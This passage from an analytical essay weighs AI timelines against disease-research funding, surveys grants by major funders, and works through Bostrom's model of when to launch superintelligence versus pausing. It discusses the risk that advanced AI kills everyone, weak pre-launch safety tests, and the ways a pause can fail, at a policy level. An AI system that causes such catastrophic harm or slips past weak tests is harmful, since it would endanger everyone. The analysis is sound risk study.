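| Year 5 | Year 30 | 18.2 | 73% |
| Year 15 | Year 40 | 12.6 | 50% |
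| Year 30 | Year 55 | 6.6 | 26% |

A project that finishes a nearly complete vaccine a few years early loses none of its value, because AI couldn't have produced the vaccine in time. Basic research that might lead to a treatment in 30 years keeps only about a quarter of its value. But quick projects usually depend on basic research funded decades earlier. If every funder dropped the slow work and human-level AI didn't arrive until 2100, there would be few quick projects to fund in the 2050s.

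### The trials and data that AI will need

Some medical work becomes more valuable if AI comes early. Suppose better-run trials and faster regulators cut the lag between human-level AI and a cure from 10 years to five. In the model, patients get the cure five years sooner if AI arrives in 3 or 24 years, but no sooner if AI takes a century, because scientists will have found the cure by then. The average gain is four years with the original chances and 4.5 years if early AI is likely. The same change in the chances cuts the research project's average gain from 12.6 years to 6.3. Better trials would also speed up every drug that AI finds, whereas the project leads to only one.

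Mousa (2026) makes a similar argument in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, written for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. If AI compresses decades of progress in biology into a few years, the main obstacle will shift from discovering treatments to approving and distributing them, especially to the poor. Mousa warns that it takes a long time to set up trial sites in poorer countries, staff their regulators, and collect data on neglected populations. If human-level AI is three years away, a trial network that takes eight years to set up would miss the first drugs but could still test later ones.

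New data may become more valuable for the same reason. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write that AI has made discoveries in mathematics that people can verify without collecting new data, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in disease to need more observations. They announced more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation to pay for such data. OpenADMET will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, because problems with this are a common reason that drugs fail, and will run contests to see whose AI predicts it best. CTD Commons will try to obtain and publish the files of abandoned drugs, including companies' correspondence with the FDA. The University of North Carolina will record which targets appear on the surface of tumor cells, and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them, to help develop personalized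 cancer vaccines.

These datasets would be useful even if human-level AI never came, because today's scientists and AI can use them. That makes them a safer choice than a project that is useful only if human-level AI arrives at a certain time. But an AI that could run its own laboratory might collect better data within months of arriving, so a dataset that takes 20 years to build, like a slow cure, could be overtaken before it is finished. Saving records that companies would otherwise throw away is a better choice, because no later AI could recreate them.

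### What an extra dollar or an extra person adds

If the prospect of AI halves a project's value, the effect is the same as doubling its price. A funder should still pay for it unless the money would do more good elsewhere, and AI timelines aren't enough to determine that. Much of the debate among effective altruists goes wrong by treating evidence that disease research is still useful, or that AI matters enormously, as if it settled where another $10 million would do the most good.

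A $10 million donation would do very little to advance AI capabilities. Companies and their suppliers are investing perhaps $600 billion in AI in 2026, so the donation would add less than 0.002%, and while chips are scarce, part of it would only raise chip prices. Someone who is counting on AI to cure Alzheimer's has little reason to donate to the companies building it, because investors are already funding them.

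AI safety work receives far less money than disease research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports grants of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for safety, security and training new people, and projects over $1 billion for 2026. The US National Institutes of Health alone has had a budget of more than $40 billion a year. An extra $10 million would add about 1% to Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 grants but only roughly 0.02% to the institutes' budget, so the money is more likely to reach a good, unfunded project in AI safety.

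But the safety field is short of people who can decide where the money should go. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when it hires one fewer grant-maker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A capable person who takes the job could get millions of dollars spent, while a further donation to Coefficient Giving may achieve nothing until someone has time to allocate it.

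Whether a medical researcher should switch therefore depends on what else they can do. A virologist could use most of her knowledge in biosecurity, where Coefficient Giving's grants have grown from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. A neurologist halfway through a promising Alzheimer's trial would leave behind knowledge that few others have, and might become only an average AI policy analyst. If AI starts producing hundreds of drugs, hospitals will need people who know how to run trials, and a field that has lost them can't replace them quickly.

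The hardest thing to estimate is how likely safety work is to succeed. Drug developers have decades of records on how often drugs get through trials, but safety researchers have no such record. Even a successful method might go unused, or might make AI more profitable and so hasten its arrival. One commenter on the forum post about AI solving everything thought that an extra dollar or hour spent on AGI had no expected effect. Suppose two donors both expect human-level AI in 2030, but one thinks a $10 million safety grant has one chance in a thousand of preventing a catastrophe, and the other thinks one in a million (invented figures). Their estimates of the grant's value differ by a factor of a thousand, while in the model, going from "late AI likely" to "early AI likely" changes the value of the disease project by less than a factor of three.

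### Whether a better forecast would help

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that people spend too much effort predicting when AGI will arrive. Surveys and expert statements had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and he doubted that slightly better evidence would persuade people who still dismissed it. Even correct forecasts had helped him less than he might have hoped. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, but they still had to examine each new system because they couldn't foresee some of the risks.

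He mainly argues that most useful actions are the same on any reasonable timeline. Companies should assess the risks of their models, governments should start regulating, and competent people should take jobs in both. He makes an exception for extremes, such as one year versus 100 years.

This argument is convincing for AI policy and also holds for bednets. It works less well for slow disease research, where the same project is worth nothing if AI comes in three years but brings treatment 19 years earlier if AI comes in 24. Very early and very late dates have also become harder to ignore. Brundage's example of a reasonable range was that AGI would probably come this century but not in the next few years. Well-informed people now give large probabilities to dates on both sides of that range.

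The model gives a rough idea of what a forecast could be worth. Suppose the funder could instead spend the money on something else, such as delivery, that does as much good as bringing the cure forward by 10 years, whatever happens with AI. Without knowing the date, the funder picks the research project and gains the equivalent of 12.6 years on average. A funder who knew the date would choose delivery if AI were three years away and research otherwise, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 19 + 0.2 × 25 = 16.6 years, about a third more. Real forecasts would add much less, and if delivery were worth 30 years, even perfect knowledge would add nothing, because the funder would always choose delivery. So Brundage is right that the date is often not worth much more study, though a funder with a large portfolio of 15-year projects has better reason than most to study it.

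### What large funders have done

Coefficient Giving has raised its spending on both sides at once. In July 2026 it increased its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The money mostly pays for delivery, such as sending vaccination teams to children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who have never had a routine vaccine, and giving infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic that cut child deaths by about 14% in a large trial. GiveWell granted $418 million in total in 2025 and expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

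Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations mainly because it expects other donors to bring much more money in later years, and it wants to fill gaps now and give charities time to grow. AI is a secondary reason. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world "massively richer" and reduce the need for health aid. If such AI becomes more likely or is expected sooner, there is more reason to spend a fixed health budget faster. This is close to the opposite of the argument for waiting. A donor who expects AI to end poverty and disease in the 2030s should try to help people before then, while money can still make a difference.

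In a 2025 exchange under *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Jackson Wagner said that a big funder who expected AGI soon and put everything into quick health gains, instead of preparing for the changes ahead, "almost seems like parody". He was talking about the very largest donors, and called ordinary gifts to effective health charities admirable. Coefficient Giving avoids this criticism by also spending over $1 billion on AI safety. Shorter timelines are one of its main reasons for hurrying that work, but it thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long.

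Coefficient Giving halved the standard for its health grants to make room for more of them. A programme previously had to save a year of healthy life for about $50 to qualify, and now it can spend $100. A research project that only just met the old standard would therefore still qualify if the prospect of AI halved its value.

Coefficient Giving's planning for AI within health is much smaller. The call for proposals that Mousa wrote is worth $10 million to $30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Coefficient Giving admits on its page *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* that the "vast majority" of its work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI.

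The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is paying for disease research now, though it might seem the funder most likely to wait for AI. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* earlier in 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and the safety of models. It has also committed $25 billion over a longer period to curing diseases and AI resilience. Its first medical programme is on Alzheimer's, where it wants AI to help find markers of the disease for use in trials, and new uses for approved drugs. Both could produce results sooner than developing a new drug. Taylor's reason is that AI can speed up medical progress, which OpenAI also tells its customers and investors.

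The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little of what it owns. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its giving has since sped up. In December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

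In November 2025, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg made Biohub, their group of biology research institutes, the main focus of their giving, with AI at the center of its work. They had set out to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century, and they now think AI could make that possible much sooner.

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. He set a closing date because he saw too many urgent problems to hold the money back, not because of AI, but it affects research much as an early AI date does. The foundation can fund a 15-year project to completion, but not a 30-year one.

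Coefficient Giving warns in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the future money it is counting on may never come, because the amount depends on the price of "extremely volatile assets", how much of that wealth goes to charity, and how much of the charity goes to health. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a commentary by someone who runs another health fund, takes the assets to be AI wealth. If that is right, health charities will have the most money if AI advances quickly. If AI stalls, AI shares will fall and the gifts will shrink, just when patients most need ordinary laboratories to succeed. Governments and donors whose wealth has little to do with AI are better placed to pay for the slow research that would then matter most.

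## Whether faster or slower AI would save more lives

If human-level AI would cure most diseases soon after arriving, then developing it sooner might be the best way to fight disease. Wood calls this the "AI first" strategy and illustrates it with a talk that Demis Hassabis gave to a Cambridge University club in February 2015. Hassabis said DeepMind's mission was to "fundamentally solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Commenters on Reddit called the goals ridiculous. In 2024 Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and by the end of that year Wood thought the "AI first" idea was changing people's investments and careers. Wood opposes the strategy, partly because he thinks it takes money away from research on aging.

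As a rough calculation, suppose that a year of AI investment at the 2026 rate of about $600 billion brings human-level AI a year closer, and that extra money speeds it up in proportion. A $10 million donation would then bring it about nine minutes closer. Around 900 people die in nine minutes, so if AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, the donation would save lives for about $11,000 each. Coefficient Giving's new standard for health grants, $100 per year of healthy life, comes to $5,000 for saving a child who then lives 50 healthy years. Vaccines and bednets that meet the standard therefore save lives for less money, even on assumptions that greatly favor AI.

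The calculation also assumes that having nine minutes less to prepare does no harm. If AI that arrives earlier is more likely to kill people, the donation could cause deaths.

### What a year's delay costs

Cotra and Piper, in *The costs of caution*, take seriously the objection that a moratorium on AI would delay treatments for patients who can't wait. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million children under five die each year. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of better ones. They argue that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

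They still want AI companies to move more slowly, because nobody could recover from the worst kind of catastrophe. One of them writes that her grandparents are in their nineties, and that faster AI may be their best chance of living more than a few years longer.

Cotra and Piper don't calculate how much added safety would justify a delay, but we can estimate it roughly. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 55 million deaths, or 0.7% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If only lives count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. The table assumes that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, whatever its size.

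| Chance that AI kills everyone if launched now | Reduction from a year's work | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 410 million |
| 20% | 2 points | 164 million |
| 10% | 1 point | 82 million |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 41 million |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 8 million |

The delay saves more than 55 million lives in the first three rows and fewer in the last two. The exact threshold is slightly lower than 0.7 points, because some of the 55 million would die in the catastrophe if AI arrived on time. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or something similar. At that level, a year's work would have to remove about a seventh of the risk, rather than a tenth, to justify the delay.

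The calculation assumes that success ends all these deaths at once. If AI could prevent only half of them, the threshold would fall to about 0.35 points. A lag before the cures arrive matters less than one might expect, because even if each cure comes ten years after human-level AI, delaying the AI by a year still delays every cure by a year, unless patients are waiting for something else, such as trials or clinics.

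It also counts all lives equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure for one disease might give them ten more years on average (an invented figure), whereas the average person would lose about 40 years in an extinction. Counting years instead of lives would lower the threshold to under 0.2 points. But if AI could also stop aging, a patient who died while waiting would lose as much as anyone who died in a catastrophe, and the threshold would go back up to 0.7.

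### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from that possibility and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient probably won't die of the disease on any one day, but the risk adds up. The operation might kill him immediately or give him many healthy years. He could wait for a better surgeon, but he might die first. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

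He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. On that basis, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it if

(1 − p) × life expectancy after success > life expectancy without it

where p is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If AI kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching then gives a longer expected life as long as p is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, for an average of 60, p would have to be below 33%.

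At a risk of 97%, launching gives each person an expected 42 years, but that average combines a 3% chance of 1,400 years with a 97% chance of dying at once. Few people would take that offer, and Bostrom says most would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount later years by 3% a year, as in one of his other versions, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to 44%.

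### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so most of the paper is about timing. Each year of waiting lets safety work reduce the risk, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. If it removes half each year, the formula gives about 3%. The table shows the best wait for several starting risks.

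| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

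The waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow but still useful. Fast work needs only a short wait, and people gain little by waiting for work that achieves almost nothing.

How long it is best to wait before launching also depends on how much people value later years. With a 50% starting risk and 10% of the risk removed each year, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical dislike of gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4 years, and launching then still carries a 21% chance of killing everyone. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

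Bostrom's basic model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 (2.5%) a year, more than three times the actual 0.7%. This gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die much later, in old age. Using 0.7% in the formula, with 10% of the risk removed each year, would lower the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. The acceptable risk would rise as today's population aged, so the best answer for a wait of several years lies between 6% and 19%.

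### Hurrying first and pausing later

A more detailed version of the model separates the years before companies can build the AI from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety work to go much faster once the AI exists, because researchers can test it directly and use it to help them. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

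Suppose the AI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. In Bostrom's model, the best pause is about nine months. If companies could also build the AI faster, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it right away and then wait about 16 months before launching it.

The case for hurrying depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes but nobody has measured. Without that burst, companies that had rushed would have a dangerous system and less time to make it safe. The case also depends on companies being willing to stop. Bostrom says any leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it couldn't pause for 16 months and stay ahead unless the others paused too.

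Safety tests could help decide when to launch, but the ones in his model are weak. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass each one four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### People who are not yet alive

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different answer. By his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the surrounding cluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But extinction would lose all future lives, and because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

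At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.7 points when only present lives count. Someone who gives the future less weight, and thinks all future people together matter ten times as much as everyone alive today, would set the threshold at about 0.06 points. A year's delay is then easily worthwhile in every row of the first table except perhaps the last, where it lowers the risk by 0.1 points.

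The two papers don't contradict each other. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. In comments under an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he doesn't consider this focus on existing people the correct view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. One critic replies that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and might have died out long ago.

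Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends the focus on people alive today. He wants faster AI because he expects it to bring billions of them better medicine and much greater prosperity. He points out that hardly anyone asks about the next few billion years outside debates about AI. That is a fair point about how people normally make decisions, but few other decisions could kill everyone, and ignoring later generations is much harder to defend when one could.

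Caring about future generations doesn't always mean waiting, either, because humanity could die out for other reasons in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the danger from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. He also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is worrying because the heads of AI companies may be among them.

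### Consent to a shared gamble

Unlike a heart patient considering surgery, people can't opt out of the launch of superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doubts they would. He thinks most people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

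Replying to a similar complaint in the comments, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. He says his calculations are meant to inform the choice, whoever should make it. This is a good defense of doing the analysis, but it doesn't show that a company or government may act on the result without asking anyone.

A vote wouldn't completely solve the problem, because some people have much more reason to hurry than others. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is in her interest if it lowers the risk from AI by just 0.07 percentage points. Someone with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that rentosertib may treat, has perhaps a 20% chance of dying in that year. If AI would cure him at once, waiting a year would be worse for him even if it eliminated a 10% risk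 from AI. Healthy people greatly outnumber patients like him, so a majority could vote for a delay that he doesn't survive.

Whether delaying AI without consent is as bad as launching it without consent depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Medical ethics usually treats causing a death as worse. A doctor may not force a risky operation on one person to save another, even if the other will die without it. Haggstrom's case is strongest for people who share that view. Someone who counts only the deaths, whatever their cause, has less reason to require a vote before launching but not before delaying.

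### Who would get the cures, and from what kind of AI

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off is a reason to launch sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and are less able to wait. For poor people, however, this depends on whether the cures reach them, and existing treatments already fail to reach many of the people who die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. A catastrophe would kill people in every country, but cures might at first reach only some countries. If AI prevented a third of the deaths it could in theory prevent, the simple sum's threshold would fall from 0.7 points to about 0.2.

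Unequal access therefore weakens the case for hurrying but doesn't remove it. AI might also make drugs cheaper or poor countries richer, as some of the LEAP forecasters expect.

Wood thinks that AI only modestly more capable than today's best, with no will of its own, could provide all the benefits of superintelligence. If so, companies could stop short of superintelligence without any patients dying as a result. But Wood doesn't show that AI of this kind would be enough. AlphaFold shows what a narrow tool can do for biology, but it doesn't run a research programme. Amodei's compressed century relies on AI that does, and such AI has something close to the independence that Wood wants to rule out.

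More modest tools could still provide much of the benefit. If they prevented half the deaths that superintelligence would, delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to about 27 million additional deaths instead of 55 million. But Bostrom warns that specialized AI could help more people make new and deadlier biological weapons, so the tools would need their own safeguards.

### Whether anyone would use the time well

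All these sums assume that the risk falls during a delay. Cotra and Piper put most of their hope in people using the extra time to work out how to build such systems safely. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong:

- Less careful developers or less cooperative countries carry on with the work.
- An exemption for national security moves AI into the military.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.
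- A short pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever gets the cures.
- Governments build a system of control to enforce the pause and then use it for other purposes.

Suppose a one-year pause has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 2 points and a 30% chance of raising it by 3 (invented figures). On average it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which is less than 0.7, so on the simple sum the pause isn't worthwhile, even though it would probably make AI safer.

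The danger of pausing AI development depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company pausing to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer than it should, and a worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. Without strong enforcement, though, a worldwide ban would shift the work to the countries that refused to join. He thinks the United States and China might manage something in between, such as suspending large training runs for a fixed time and letting inspectors check that the biggest data centers are idle.

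The brief pauses at OpenAI in 2026 are weak evidence of what a year-long pause would achieve. The ways a pause can fail are reasons to design it carefully or keep it short, but they don't justify spending money to speed AI up, which would leave less time for safety work even if nobody ever organized a pause. Bostrom himself says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

### If human-level AI is decades away

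The 55 million deaths a year matter whenever human-level AI arrives, but its arrival date affects how many people alive now it could save. If it is three years away, about 165 million people will die first at the current rate, and speeding it up by a year would save a third of them. If it is 50 years away, about 2.7 billion people will die first, and speeding it up by a year would save 2% of them. Someone who is 40 now would be 90 by then. Most adults alive today would die before it arrived, whether companies hurried or paused for a year. They would depend on ordinary medicine, helped by whatever AI existed in the meantime.

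A later arrival also leaves more time for safety work. In Bostrom's detailed model, if safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, 20 years of it reduces a 20% risk to about 7%. The best pause is then less than four months, compared with about 16 months if the AI is available immediately.

Disease research can change how long it makes sense to wait. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years, slows age-related decline by 90%. People could then put off superintelligence for 50 years with about the same chance of dying as they now face in less than ten. He thinks a breakthrough like this is more likely if human-level AI takes several decades. Smaller advances would also make delay easier to justify. If medicine halved the number of deaths each year, a year's delay would need only half as large a gain in safety to be worthwhile.
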